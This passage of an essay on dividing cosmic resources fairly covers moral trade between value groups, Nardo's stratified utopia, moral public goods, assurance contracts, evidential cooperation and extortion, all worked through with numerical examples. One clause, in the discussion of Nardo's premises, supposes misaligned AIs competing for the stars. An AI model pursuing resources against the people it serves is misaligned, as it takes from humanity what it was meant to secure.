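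People seem fairly open to moral trade. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2025) surveyed about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 election. Large majorities were willing to make deals with the other side over party politics, and smaller majorities over reproductive rights. People with stronger views were less willing, which is discouraging if the people who care most about the cosmos are also the most committed. Respondents worried most about whether the other side was honest and would keep its word, and next about treating beliefs as goods for sale. When Pelc tried to make the idea seem normal by describing how legislators trade votes, people became less willing. It is also easier to agree to a deal in a survey than to go through with one.

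Forethought's essay on compromise expresses hope that advanced AI will remove many of these obstacles. AI could make contracts unbreakable, and AI delegates could find deals that people would miss, at very little cost. This would help most with factual trust. An unbreakable contract doesn't reveal what someone would have done without it. It also wouldn't persuade people who think a trade is wrong even though it improves the world, as some think about carbon offsets.

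Distance also makes deals harder to negotiate and enforce. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, which is 110 million light years across. Representatives from the edge, sent as radio signals, would take 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would take as long to travel back. Settlers in a distant galaxy could also break their promises and destroy any inspectors. Tomasik therefore suggests making the deal before anyone sets out. Each faction could get its own region, or every spacecraft could carry the same agreed mixture of projects. But this works only if the settlers keep their goals for billions of years, which may be very hard to guarantee.

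### What groups could still exchange

With excellent advice, people would disagree less about the facts, so fewer trades would come from different predictions. Moorhouse and MacAskill list four other differences that could still make trade worthwhile in a technologically mature society:

- Location: some groups may care especially about the Solar System, while others don't mind where their resources are.
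- Type of resource: some may want rocky planets at a comfortable distance from their star, and others may want to preserve the most beautiful regions of space.
- Patience: some may want goods soon, for instance to benefit people already alive, and others may be happy to wait.
- Attitude to risk: even an extremely advanced civilisation may not know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

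The last difference can produce large gains by itself. Suppose an easily satisfied group owns ten galaxies in a remote region, and there is a 50% chance that aliens have already taken them all. A linear group owns one galaxy that is certainly empty. The first group scores 0.999 if its galaxies are free and zero if they are taken, so its expected score is about 0.5. If the groups swap, the first group is certain to score 0.99, and the linear group goes from one galaxy to an expected five. Forethought's paper on moral public goods uses similar reasoning to predict that people with linear preferences will eventually own most resources.

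In the running example, though, the 10,000 galaxies are identical and certain to be available, so the linear groups have to offer something other than galaxies in trade. If a group gives them 99 of its 100 galaxies, its score falls from 0.9999 to 0.9901. What they offer has to be worth more to it than that loss.

Suppose the hundred groups have also divided the Solar System equally, and the ninety care about it far more than about anything beyond it. The ten linear groups could give their tenth to the ninety, leaving each of the ninety with a ninth more of the Solar System. The linear groups would lose practically nothing, because they see their share as part of one star system among quadrillions. They could also offer their early income or promise never to create suffering in the galaxies they receive in return. The ninety would probably accept, but might not, because it is hard to find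 something to offer people who already have nearly everything they want.

### The example after trade

If all ninety sell and keep one galaxy each, the ten linear groups together hold 9,910 galaxies. Each has 991 and a score of 0.099, nearly ten times its score before trading. This is almost the same as they got under Nash's solution when nobody had a right to a share. Here, every group has a right to 100 galaxies and sells only if it prefers what the buyers offer.

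The average score across all hundred groups stays close to 0.90, because the ninety each lose about 0.01 by giving up galaxies, before counting the payment, while the ten each gain about 0.09. But if one of the ten linear views is correct, trade has made the future almost ten times as valuable.

Now change the number of linear groups and keep everything else the same.

| Linear groups out of 100 | Score of each before trade | Score of each after trade |
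|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.495 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.198 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.099 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.050 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

A single linear group that trades with ninety-nine easily satisfied ones gets a near-best future, even though it started with a hundredth of the galaxies. It would still score 0.97 if every seller kept three galaxies instead of one. If there are two linear groups, both fall just short of a mostly-great future. As long as most groups are easily satisfied, the linear groups get nearly all the galaxies through trade, and each one's score depends on how many linear groups share them.

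The table assumes that one of the trading groups holds the correct moral view. Ord points out that trade could make the world worse if nobody holds that view, but he thinks this is unlikely. His reason is that people's moral views probably cluster near the truth, so changes that look good to them will usually be real improvements. This is a good reason to expect trade to help, but a weaker reason to expect a mostly-great future. If mostly-great futures are as narrow a target as Moorhouse and MacAskill believe, a future guided by a view close to the correct one could still miss most of the value.

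### Nearby space for some and distant galaxies for others

Cleo Nardo (2025) gives the most optimistic picture of such a bargain in *Stratified Utopia*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Nardo contrasts mundane values, such as raising children and going to parties, with exotic ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. Mundane values need a limited amount of ordinary matter, fairly near and fairly soon. Exotic values benefit from every extra galaxy, and benefit just as much if it is billions of light years away or everything in it is simulated. Many people hold values of both kinds. In a stratified utopia, mundane values get the region around Earth and exotic values get the rest, so each gets about 99 per cent of what it could have had.

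In Nardo's worked example, a group with mundane values gains 100 points from all the nearby resources and 1 from all the distant ones. For a group with exotic values, the numbers are reversed. Each group scores 50.5 if each gets half of everything, but 100 out of a possible 101 if each gets the resources it prefers. Nash's solution and the equal-gains rule of Kalai and Smorodinsky both produce this second division.

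The spheres around Earth would become stranger the farther out they were. The innermost would be a world like ours without factory farming or extreme poverty. Further out, people would live for centuries, and the spheres beyond that would hold simulated worlds and minds unlike ours. The outermost might contain nothing conscious, only the arrangement of matter that people would value most after ideal reflection.

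Nardo thinks this outcome has about a 5 per cent chance, based on rough odds for four premises:

- Resources go to the values that care about them most (75 per cent).
- Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence when people divide up space (50 per cent).
- The two kinds of value still want different resources at that point (45 per cent).
- The division lasts (30 per cent).

Each premise could fail. Humanity could die out first, or whoever controls the resources could use them to frustrate other people's values. One set of values could dominate, or misaligned AIs could also want the stars, so that other groups would have to give up more to get them. Groups with mundane values could come to want distant galaxies. And an agreement made today might not bind anyone in a billion years, especially if attacking a galaxy is easier than defending it.

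Multiplying Nardo's tentative odds for the premises gives 5 per cent, but the premises may not be independent. For example, a binding agreement made early would help the division last, and it would come before people's values had much time to change. Anyone who assumes survival, a fair division and free trade has also accepted most of the first two premises. Multiplying the odds of the other two gives between 13 and 14 per cent.

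A commenter on the essay objected that it starts from an attractive future and then looks for reasons to expect it, and that a war over values would more likely end with one winner taking everything. Nardo accepted the first criticism. The commenter also pointed out that some people's utopias are terrible by other people's standards. One person may see wild nature as full of suffering, and another may see a world managed entirely by AI as torture. Nardo replied that people who want to abolish suffering in nature usually care about its scale, so they should care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. But the essay's solution doesn't work for contested holy sites. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if someone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it.

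The inner regions may also need protection from the outer ones. Nardo suggests firewalls that stop people near Earth from learning what happens further out, so that ordinary life keeps its meaning. Many of them would then unknowingly lead worse lives than they could have had elsewhere. To make up for this, Nardo proposes offering most of them a move outwards when they die, if they would want it on reflection.

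For a linear view, the most important problem with Nardo's calculation is that it treats exotic values as a single party. A single party can get 99 per cent of what it wants because it has all the distant galaxies to itself. If ten exotic views want different things from those galaxies, each gets about a tenth, as in the running example.

The same gap appears in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, by Baum and Owe (2022) of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. They imagine a genie that can do anything the laws of physics allow but can't do any moral reasoning, and ask what humanity should wish for. They propose preserving Earth and its surroundings for humans and other existing life, and rearranging the rest of the reachable cosmos to produce as much moral value as possible. They leave open where the boundary should be, what should happen inside it, and which kind of value to maximise outside it, which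 is the question the linear groups disagree about.

Their main argument is that neither side gives up much. The Sun is one of at least a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way, so even a generous reserve around Earth would take up very little of the cosmos. Nick Bostrom argued for a similar division in 2014, with the Milky Way set aside for humanity and almost everything else turned into matter arranged for maximum pleasure.

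Baum and Owe consider two opposing objections. Someone who thinks moral value should always be as great as possible will see no reason to exempt Earth, and Baum and Owe admit they can't definitively refute this. Others think natural processes have value even where nothing lives, and would leave the whole cosmos alone. Baum and Owe doubt this view because Earth seems far more valuable than any dead planet. Still, a fair division would give its supporters a share too. If they wanted as many galaxies as possible left untouched, they would be one more linear group competing for galaxies.

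### Goods that serve two views at once

So far, each linear group has been indifferent to what the others make. But some uses of resources, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call hybrid goods, may appeal to several views at once. Suppose hedonists want bliss, another group cares mainly about wisdom, and each has 5,000 of the 10,000 galaxies. If they work separately, both score 0.5. If they instead fill all the galaxies with beings who are blissful and wise, and each group thinks the result is 80 per cent as good as its own ideal, both score 0.8. In a note, MacAskill suggests measuring a party's gain by the extra resources it would have needed to do as well without trade. Here, that is 3,000 galaxies for each group.

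A hybrid good can at most double the scores of two equal linear groups. If the hybrid is worth a fraction q of each group's ideal, both scores go from 0.5 to q, which can't exceed 1. With n equal groups, each score goes from 1/n to q, so it is multiplied by n × q. Multiplying scores by a hundred would take something nearly ideal on a hundred different views at once. Forethought's paper on moral public goods expresses doubt that such a good would usually exist.

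Smaller gains require much less. After trade in the running example, each of the ten linear groups has about a tenth of the galaxies, so using all the galaxies for a hybrid that every group rated at 0.3 would triple their scores. Groups could also keep their galaxies separate and each sacrifice a little of their own value to benefit the others. Suppose two groups each had half the galaxies, and each gave up 5 per cent of the value of its share to make that share 20 per cent as good as the other group's ideal. Both would then score 0.575 instead of 0.5.

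How much hybrids can help depends on how much better the best uses of resources are than ordinary ones. If a view's ideal use is a thousand times better than a typical use, a hybrid designed for ten views will probably achieve far less than 0.1 of the ideal on most of them, and each group would do better alone. If the ideal is only five times better, even a typical use achieves 0.2 of it, and a good hybrid could achieve much more. Moorhouse and MacAskill think large gains from trade between linear views are unlikely, because the best use on each view is probably very specific. That follows from their narrow-target thesis, so anyone who doubts it should be more hopeful about hybrids.

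Similar views may gain least from each other. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Claudia could create worlds where people worship Annie's god and live in unspoiled forests. Annie and Bob can't do anything similar, because both agree that nobody can worship both gods at once. Two hedonists who disagree about which physical process produces the most pleasure could have the same problem. So if reflection brings people closer together but not all the way, it could leave them with less to gain from hybrids. (If Annie saw some value in any sincere worship, she and Bob could pool their resources to support it, which is a different kind of deal.)

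### Whether people stay easily satisfied

The gains in the example depend on ninety groups still wanting very little when they trade. By then, these groups may be immensely rich and may have spent a long time reflecting on their values.

Some wants seem to have natural limits. Nardo imagines learning that the universe is ten times bigger than we thought, and notices that this wouldn't matter to the part of a person that enjoys weekend parties. Religious people who love Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges can't satisfy that love with a copy in another galaxy. Some values also lead people to avoid reflection that might change those values. A parent who wants to protect their family may refuse to follow an argument that would weaken that wish.

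The thought experiment is weak evidence, as Nardo admits. People think about the size of the universe abstractly, and might feel differently if someone offered them a real galaxy. Someone might also tell an AI to make them as much money as possible, and the AI would then compete for distant galaxies that the person never wanted. Others might come to want more without intending to, because they talk to AIs until they care about digital minds, or learn enough physics to stop thinking that "here" and "now" are special.

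The effect of competition for status is harder to judge. A person who wants to be richer than their neighbours will always want more, and may buy galaxies to stay ahead. Nardo replies that people show off with things that are expensive rather than heavy, and that scarce places near Earth would cost far more per unit of matter than remote galaxies. Rivals would also have good reason to limit a contest that uses up resources without changing who is ahead. But people today often fail to agree on such limits, so this is only partly reassuring.

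Even a weak linear desire for more galaxies could matter, since very rich people spend mostly on whatever they tire of least. Suppose each of the ninety also values every galaxy at a constant 0.00001 on the same scale as its score. Once a group has more than about 32 galaxies, that constant exceeds what another galaxy adds by satisfying its ordinary wants. The group might still sell its remote galaxies for something it values more near home, but it would no longer regard them as nearly worthless.

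If just ten of the ninety groups develop linear wants, each for something different, the number of linear groups doubles to twenty, and the original ten groups' scores fall by half, from 0.099 to 0.050.

If the ten converts instead all adopted the same existing linear view, that view would have the support of eleven of the twenty linear groups, control about 5,460 galaxies and score 0.55. Wealth alone gives people no reason to choose the same view, so this would happen only if reflection led them to agree.

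## Paying together for goods that many groups value

After trade, each of the ten linear groups in the example still scores only about 0.10, because they compete for the same galaxies and none values what the others build. But people with very different aims may also care a little about some of the same things. In its paper on moral public goods, Forethought argues that even a weak shared concern could bring people with linear views much larger gains than ordinary trade.

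Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which nobody else cares about, or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values both in proportion to how much exists, but values a galaxy of simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good.

If the groups act separately, each builds its favourite project, simulations, and gets 1 unit of value. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets a million galaxies of it at 0.001 units per galaxy, or 1,000 units, so each is a thousand times better off by its own values.

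More generally, if n people with equal resources each value the shared good at a fraction m of their own project, and they all switch to funding the shared good, each gets n × m times as much value as before. Switching is worthwhile when m is greater than 1/n, so the larger the group, the less each member needs to value the shared good. A hybrid good, by contrast, gets harder to design the more views it has to serve.

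Each owner's score can still be very low after a thousandfold gain. The best future for any one owner would be a million galaxies of that owner's simulations, worth a million units. On the scale from 0 to 1, the deal raises each owner's score from 0.000001 to 0.001, and no deal of this kind can raise it above m. Forethought's hope for a near-best future depends instead on judging the result by the correct moral view. If the shared good is the best possible use of matter on that view, and self-simulations are worth almost nothing, the same deal raises the score from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

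### Poor relief and the kingdom of nobles

The reasoning comes from an argument about poverty that, as Forethought notes, Milton Friedman made in *Capitalism and Freedom* in 1962. Friedman disliked seeing poverty and benefited from its relief whoever paid for it, so people like him might all be willing to contribute "provided everyone else did". He thought social pressure could get everyone to contribute in a small community, but much less easily in a large, impersonal one.

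The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave such goods their name in *Moral public goods* (2020). He imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about themselves as about all the peasants together. If welfare grows with the logarithm of income, a coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble. But the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves, so by the noble's values, giving the coin away is only a hundredth as good as keeping it.

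But if a tax takes one coin from every noble, a thousand coins reach the peasants, which each noble values ten times as much as keeping their own coin. So nobles who would never give to charity could all vote for heavy taxes on themselves. Christiano was answering the libertarian David Friedman, who had argued that if almost everyone wants to feed the hungry, somebody will do it without the government's help.

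### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

Forethought works out a larger case, in which each person's utility is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

Here x is what the person spends on basics such as food and shelter, y is what they spend on simulations of themselves, and g is what the whole population spends on the shared good. There are 10 billion people, and total wealth is $100 trillion. People soon have enough of the basics, but they always want more of the other two goods. To each person, a dollar spent on self-simulations is worth 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

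Suppose first that one ruler owns everything. After the ruler has spent x dollars on basics, another dollar spent on them adds 1/(2√x) to the ruler's utility. This gain falls to 0.025 when x reaches 400, so the ruler spends $400 on basics and the rest on self-simulations.

With equal shares and no coordination, each person has $10,000 and reasons as the ruler did. Each spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on self-simulations, so the shared good again gets nothing.

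If they coordinate, so that each person pays a dollar only if everyone does, then each dollar a person pays means $10 billion in total for the shared good. This is worth 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to each person, twice as much as a dollar spent on self-simulations. It is also worth more than another dollar of basics once a person has spent more than $100 on them. So each person spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on the shared good.

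| | Basics | Self-simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Equal shares with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination raises each person's utility from 260 to 505, although it leaves them with no self-simulations and fewer basics.

The result has a sharp threshold. If only 4 billion people coordinated, a dollar from each toward the shared good would be worth 0.02 to every one of them, less than a dollar spent on self-simulations, so they would buy none of the shared good. Above the threshold, caring ten times as much about the shared good would raise spending on it only from $99 trillion to $99.99 trillion. Forethought concludes that what people agree on may matter more than how much they care about it.

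Nobody knows the real ratio between the two concerns. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. At a ratio of a few thousand, it would be enough for a few thousand people with equal power to take part, but a ratio of a few billion would require a few billion people, a large fraction of everyone alive today.

### When preferences have another shape

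The model assumes that people never tire of self-simulations or of the shared good. Forethought also checks other kinds of preferences. In one case, both a person's own projects and the shared good bring diminishing returns. A simple version is u = √x + k√g, where x is now everything a person spends on their own projects. With a hundred people and k = 0.1, the share of all resources that goes to the shared good is:

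- 0.01 per cent if the hundred people don't coordinate;
- 1 per cent if one ruler owns everything;
- 50 per cent if the hundred people coordinate.

The ruler does better than the uncoordinated public because one person gets tired of private projects sooner than a hundred people do. Spreading power among people who can't coordinate can therefore reduce spending on what everyone values. In this example, coordination more than makes up for this, because each person's contribution brings in contributions from the 99 others.

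With some preferences, a ruler funds a shared good more than even a coordinated public would. Suppose each person wants exactly one unit of private goods and values the shared good so little that they take that unit before contributing anything. A ruler keeps one unit and gives the rest to the shared good, while a public of a thousand people keeps a thousand. If there are 2,000 units in total, the shared good gets 1,999 from the ruler or 1,000 from the public. If there are a million, it gets 999,999 from the ruler or 999,000 from the public. The ruler's proportional advantage almost disappears once everyone is very rich, as they probably would be if they were dividing up galaxies.

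Fixed budgets are a more serious problem for the argument. People who learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought rarely give a much larger share of their income. If everyone always spends 2 per cent on shared goods, those goods get $2 trillion out of $100 trillion whether one ruler controls all the money, everyone has an equal share, or people use some scheme to coordinate their spending. A person might budget this way as a compromise between their selfish and altruistic preferences, but such a compromise wouldn't always produce a fixed split. If selfish spending had diminishing returns and altruistic spending had linear ones, the altruistic share would grow with wealth.

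Christiano also doubts that people give as if they put fixed weights on their own welfare and on that of strangers. Someone who counts a stranger's welfare as a ten-millionth of their own should still care hundreds of times more about the world's billions of strangers together than about themselves, and vote accordingly, but few people do. Christiano thinks people give to distant causes in much the way they contribute to a local park. His doubt is a good reason to distrust the largest gains in the case of the galaxy owners, because that case depends on taking tiny weights literally and multiplying them by enormous numbers.

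The history of foreign aid supports the same conclusion. If voters in rich countries badly wanted to end poverty and held back only because others might not pay, they should have been eager for binding treaties. Rich countries have shared an aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income since 1970, and most have never met it.

### Why people would rather let others pay

In the model with 10 billion people, someone who keeps their whole $10,000 while everyone else pays gets a utility of 755, instead of the 505 they would get by paying too. They can spend all their money on self-simulations and still enjoy the shared good, whose funding falls by only $9,900 out of $99 trillion. Everyone has the same incentive to keep their money, but if everyone does, each person gets a utility of only 260.

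Providers of some public goods can get people to pay by excluding at least some of those who don't. Harbours, for example, may once have paid for lighthouses by charging the ships that docked there. But someone who is glad that a distant civilisation is flourishing will be just as glad if they paid nothing towards it.

An assurance contract is meant to solve the problem by ensuring that nobody pays unless enough people sign. If everyone must sign, each person has a good reason to do so, but one stubborn or confused person can block the contract. If only 90 per cent must sign, a single refusal doesn't block it, so people have a reason to refuse.

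Forethought models a contract of this kind with a thousand people who each value each dollar spent on the shared good at one cent. If 900 sign, each signer pays a dollar and everyone gets $9 of value. If everyone is equally likely to sign, the only probability above zero at which nobody would gain by changing their decision is about 89.5 per cent. The contract then succeeds about a third of the time.

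In a group of 100 million, each person might value a dollar of the shared good at a thousandth of a cent. A successful contract would give each person $900 of value for a dollar, but its chance of success is about 0.001 per cent, because one signature hardly ever decides the outcome. Even if each person signs with a probability of 90 per cent, which makes the vote as close as possible, the chance that exactly one more signature is needed is about 1 in 7,500. Signing is then worth about 12 cents on average but costs about 50 cents, since a signer pays the dollar only if the contract takes effect, which happens about half the time. If people valued the shared good a hundred times more, signing would be well worth it, and Forethought finds that the contract would succeed 99 per cent of the time.

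These figures assume that nobody knows who else will sign. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) point out that when a public good is all or nothing, voluntary participation can have efficient equilibria. In the group of a thousand, for instance, a coordinator could name 900 people and tell them that the contract fails if any of them refuses. Each would then do best to sign. A trusted AI might be able to organise this, but the 900 would have to accept that the other hundred pay nothing, and one unpredictable person among them could still make the contract fail.

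Cleverer schemes face a general obstacle, which is that people may gain by staying out. Since the 1970s, economists have designed rules that lead people to fund the right amount of a public good once they take part. Saijo and Yamato (2010), in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation*, asked whether people would choose to take part. In one of their examples, two people have 3 and 4 units of income. If both join, they pay 2 and 3 units, which produces 5 units of the public good. If the first person stays out, they keep all their income and still enjoy the 3 units that the second person pays for, so their utility rises from 4.2 to 5.2. The second person would also rather stay out if the first one joins.

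The problem gets worse as groups grow. Saijo and Yamato consider people who give some weight to private spending and the rest to the public good, and ask when the person who would contribute least drops out. In a group of two, that person drops out if private spending has more than half the weight. In a group of ten, a weight of 3 per cent is enough, and in a group of a hundred, less than 0.2 per cent is enough.

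Their most general theorem covers any scheme in which the existing members don't pay more in total when somebody new joins. A new member then adds at most their own contribution to the public good, so anyone who values a dollar spent on themselves at least as much as a dollar spent on the public good will stay out. In Forethought's model, everyone values a dollar spent on themselves 5 billion times as much. A scheme can avoid this result only by making other people's payments depend on yours, as a unanimous contract does. Saijo and Yamato note that a designer could do this by cancelling the project unless everybody joins, but would need the power to stop anyone else from producing the good.

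The theorems cover only a single round in which people know each other's preferences, so repeated dealings might work better. Saijo and Yamato also cite experiments in which people cooperated more than the theory predicts, partly because they were willing to take a loss to punish free-riders. Wakayama and Yamato later found that when people can choose whether to join, simple donations may fund more of a public good than schemes designed to be perfectly efficient.

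Very advanced technology may remove some obstacles to paying together but create another. If an AI could read everyone's preferences and offer each person a deal they would accept, a person who expected this could alter their mind so that they no longer cared about the shared good. The AI would then leave them out of the deal, and other people would still pay for what they originally wanted. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to pay. The AI could promise in advance to cancel the project unless everyone who had ever cared about it contributed, but then people would race to alter their minds before it made the promise.

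### The case for taxes

Forethought proposes the traditional solution, in which a government makes everyone pay. In the model, all 10 billion people would vote for a tax that would raise them from 260 to 505, although hardly any would pay alone. Social norms also get people to contribute, but probably only in communities of hundreds or thousands. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely while keeping one government, or a few, that can tax people and fund the shared goods they vote for.

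This is hard to reconcile with the simplest fair division, in which each person owns their galaxies outright and trades as they please. Absolute ownership protects people from a greedy majority, but it also lets each owner refuse to contribute. A world of millions of independent states would have the same problem. A government on Earth could hardly collect the tax after owners had set out for their galaxies, so people would probably have to attach it to the galaxies beforehand, perhaps by requiring each owner to use part of every galaxy for the shared good.

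A tax also makes people pay for things they don't value. Christiano accepts that entirely selfish people would lose from redistribution and isn't very troubled by it. The losses are more troubling if they fall on the few people with the right moral view. *Public Goods, Participation Constraints and Democracy*, by the economist Grüner, suggests that such losses might be reduced. Many impossibility results assume that a person who rejects a scheme can prevent the public good from being provided. Grüner shows that if rejection instead leads to a majority vote with equal payments, there may be efficient schemes that nobody expects to leave them worse off than the vote would. The power to tax could then go mostly unused, because the prospect of the vote would give people a reason to agree to something better.

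### Cooperating with people beyond reach

There may be a way to fund shared goods without contracts or taxes. Suppose two copies of the same computer program, with no contact between them, must each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. But because they are copies, they will make the same choice, and both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the best expected outcome, counting the act itself as evidence of what else will happen, so it recommends cooperating. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes, so it recommends cheating.

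In 2017, Caspar Oesterheld proposed evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which applies this reasoning to the whole universe. If the universe is big enough, it contains huge numbers of beings who think much as we do but whom we can never reach. If we decide to help with what they value, that is evidence that they will help with what we value.

Forethought applies this to shared goods. Suppose a million beings elsewhere make the same choices as you, but only a thousand of them share your private project. If you move a dollar from your project to the shared good, the others do the same with theirs. Your project loses a thousand dollars and the shared good gains a million, so the switch is worthwhile if you value a dollar spent on the shared good more than a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on your project. Completely selfish people get an even better rate, because they lose only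 the value of their own dollar when everyone moves money away from private projects.

Free-riding then stops making sense, because a person who decides to keep their money learns that all the others have kept theirs too. A single ruler would have the same reason to pay as a democratic public. ECL could therefore raise the value of many kinds of future, but it gives fair pluralism no special advantage over dictatorship.

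The argument assumes a very large universe, beings whose choices are correlated with ours even though their values differ, and a decision theory that considers what our choices are evidence of as well as what they cause. Many philosophers reject such theories. The FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* replies that someone with only a little confidence in evidential decision theory might still follow it, because much more is at stake if it is right. The FAQ also concedes that beings elsewhere may face different options from ours, which makes it hard to know what counts as cooperating. It suggests that everyone could commit to promoting the combined values of all who cooperate.

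The crux is how often beings who choose alike also want the same things. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows why this matters. With two kinds of values, let p be your estimate of the share of correlated beings whose values differ from yours. A compromise pays only if

p × (what you gain when one of them compromises) ≥ (1 − p) × (what you lose when one of your own kind does).

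The gain has to match the loss if p is one half, and be 99 times as large if p is 1 per cent. In one of Treutlein's examples, the benefits shrink roughly in proportion to the square of p, because each side gives less to the other and expects less in return. Treutlein also found that a compromise among everybody can be unstable, since some cooperators may do better by forming a smaller group.

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that p may be small, because agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values. If 900,000 of the million beings shared your private project, switching would be worthwhile only if you valued the shared good at least nine-tenths as much as that project. Researchers at Forethought disagree about how closely agents' values correlate with their ways of making decisions. Until someone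 finds a way to estimate this, ECL is too uncertain to add much to an estimate of how well the future will go.

### The ten linear groups pool their galaxies

In the running example, each of the ten linear groups has 991 galaxies after trade and a score of 0.099. Suppose all ten also value some shared good, and each group values a galaxy used for it 0.3 times as much as a galaxy used for its own best project. If they use all 9,910 galaxies for the shared good, each group scores 0.3 × 0.991, or about 0.30. The ninety easily satisfied groups keep their scores of 0.99.

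| Value of the shared good to each linear group | Score without pooling | Score with pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.099 | 0.050 |
| 0.10 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| 0.30 | 0.099 | 0.297 |
| 0.51 | 0.099 | 0.505 |
| 0.90 | 0.099 | 0.892 |

The groups gain only if they value the shared good more than a tenth as much as their own best project. The future becomes mostly great by their own values only if they value the shared good at least slightly more than half as much as that project. This requires much more agreement about what is valuable than the galaxy owners needed. With a million parties, a faint common interest can justify a deal, but free-riding makes the deal hard to reach, whereas ten parties can negotiate a unanimous contract.

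Some groups would still be tempted to stay out. If nine groups pool and the tenth keeps its own project, the tenth scores 0.37 instead of 0.30. The other nine can refuse to start without it, but that threat would be partly a bluff, since any four groups would gain by pooling without the rest.

The example also assumes that each group acts as one. But 100 million people who share a religion might each mainly want a galaxy for themselves and their relatives. Unless such groups could get their members to contribute, they would never build the shrines, and no linear group would reach even 0.099. So members have to pool some of their resources within groups before the bargain between groups can work.

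### Whether the good people share is the best one

These scores use the ten groups' own values, and the table assumes that all ten value the shared good at 0.3. How good pooling is according to the correct moral view depends on which view is correct.

| If the correct view is | Score without pooling | Score with pooling |
|---|---|---|
| that of one of the ten groups | 0.099 | 0.297 |
| that the shared good is the best use of matter and the ten projects are worthless | 0 | 0.991 |
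| that the shared good is a thousandth as good as the best use and the ten projects are worthless | 0 | 0.001 |

Forethought's optimism depends on something like the middle row. If there are moral facts, many people may give at least some weight to whatever is best from an impartial point of view, which would make it a natural thing to pay for together even if nobody put it first. This is the strongest argument for expecting a fair, pluralistic future to be near-best on a linear view, because it can succeed even if everyone is mostly selfish.

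But people may pool their resources for something their own group values instead of the thing with the widest appeal. In a population of 10 billion, suppose a nationalist values a unit spent on self-simulations at 1, a unit spent on their nation at 0.01, and a unit spent on a good everyone shares at 0.0001. A deal in which a billion nationals each spend one unit on their nation is worth 10 million to the nationalist, while a deal in which all 10 billion people each spend one unit on the shared good is worth only 1 million, so the nationalist prefers the deal with fewer people. Taxes and contracts could therefore pay for a few dozen enormous national or religious projects, each with a few per cent of the galaxies.

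Even a good that all humans value may reflect human tastes. People may favour societies of happy, human-like minds even if other kinds of mind could have much more joy or freedom with the same resources. Cooperation through ECL might correct for this, because it could include aliens with very different histories. But those aliens might share only aims that help any civilisation last, such as survival and growth, and these may have no value in themselves.

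Today's agreement on goods such as health and wealth is a poor guide to what people will share later. Forethought's essay on compromise attributes this agreement partly to the usefulness of such goods for almost any goal. Christiano's examples of moral public goods include relieving poverty and protecting nature, but a civilisation dividing up galaxies would have ended poverty long before, and would have to agree on what to do with matter that nobody needs. By then people might share no further aims to pool resources for, and if their aims had become identical they would not need to pool.

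Groups could also agree to fund something useless or harmful. Forethought mentions vast nature reserves, which it counts as worthless, and excessive punishment of wrongdoers, which would be worse than the private pleasures it replaced. Forethought expects such agreements to be less common than good ones because people's values rarely conflict directly. A group that pools its resources around one concern may also be easier to threaten.

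The narrow-target thesis makes the middle row of the table less likely. If the best uses of matter are thousands of times better than typical ones, a vague shared liking for happiness and beauty won't be enough to achieve them, so the last row is a more natural guess. But a broadly appealing good could be nearly as valuable as the best uses if those are only a few times better than typical ones, and pooling could then help a fair future capture most of the achievable value.

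## Losses from threats, bans and concentrated power

Pooling raises each of the ten linear groups to about 0.30, but only if nobody uses a galaxy to hurt anyone else, the other ninety groups allow the shared project, and the ten still control their galaxies when they start building it. A fair division followed by free trade does not guarantee any of these conditions.

### How a threat differs from a trade

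Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't care about them at all. If Alice keeps animals anyway and Bob pays her to treat them better, that is a trade. If she says she will mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources, and she would otherwise have no reason to mistreat them, that is a threat. According to Forethought's essay on compromise, Bob thinks a trade leaves the world no worse, but after a threat he will probably think the world would have been better if Alice had never existed, because either the animals suffer or Alice spends his resources on things he doesn't value.

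*Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, since any demand Bob is willing to meet leaves both of them better off than if Alice carries out the threat. But other people may be watching. If Bob gives in, they learn that threats work on him, and if Alice backs down, nobody will believe her next threat. Both have a reason to hold firm, so the animals may suffer even though neither Alice nor Bob wants that.

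The more a group cares about something, the more an extortionist can demand. Suppose one of the linear groups, with 991 galaxies after trade, thinks a galaxy of misery is thirty times as bad as a galaxy of its own best project is good. Someone who could credibly threaten to create ten galaxies of misery could demand up to 300 of the group's galaxies, which would lower the group's score from 0.099 to 0.069. This threat wouldn't work on a group that cared only about its shrines. People with the correct moral view may also be less willing to threaten others. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that such people could therefore lose most of their resources even if nobody carries out a threat.

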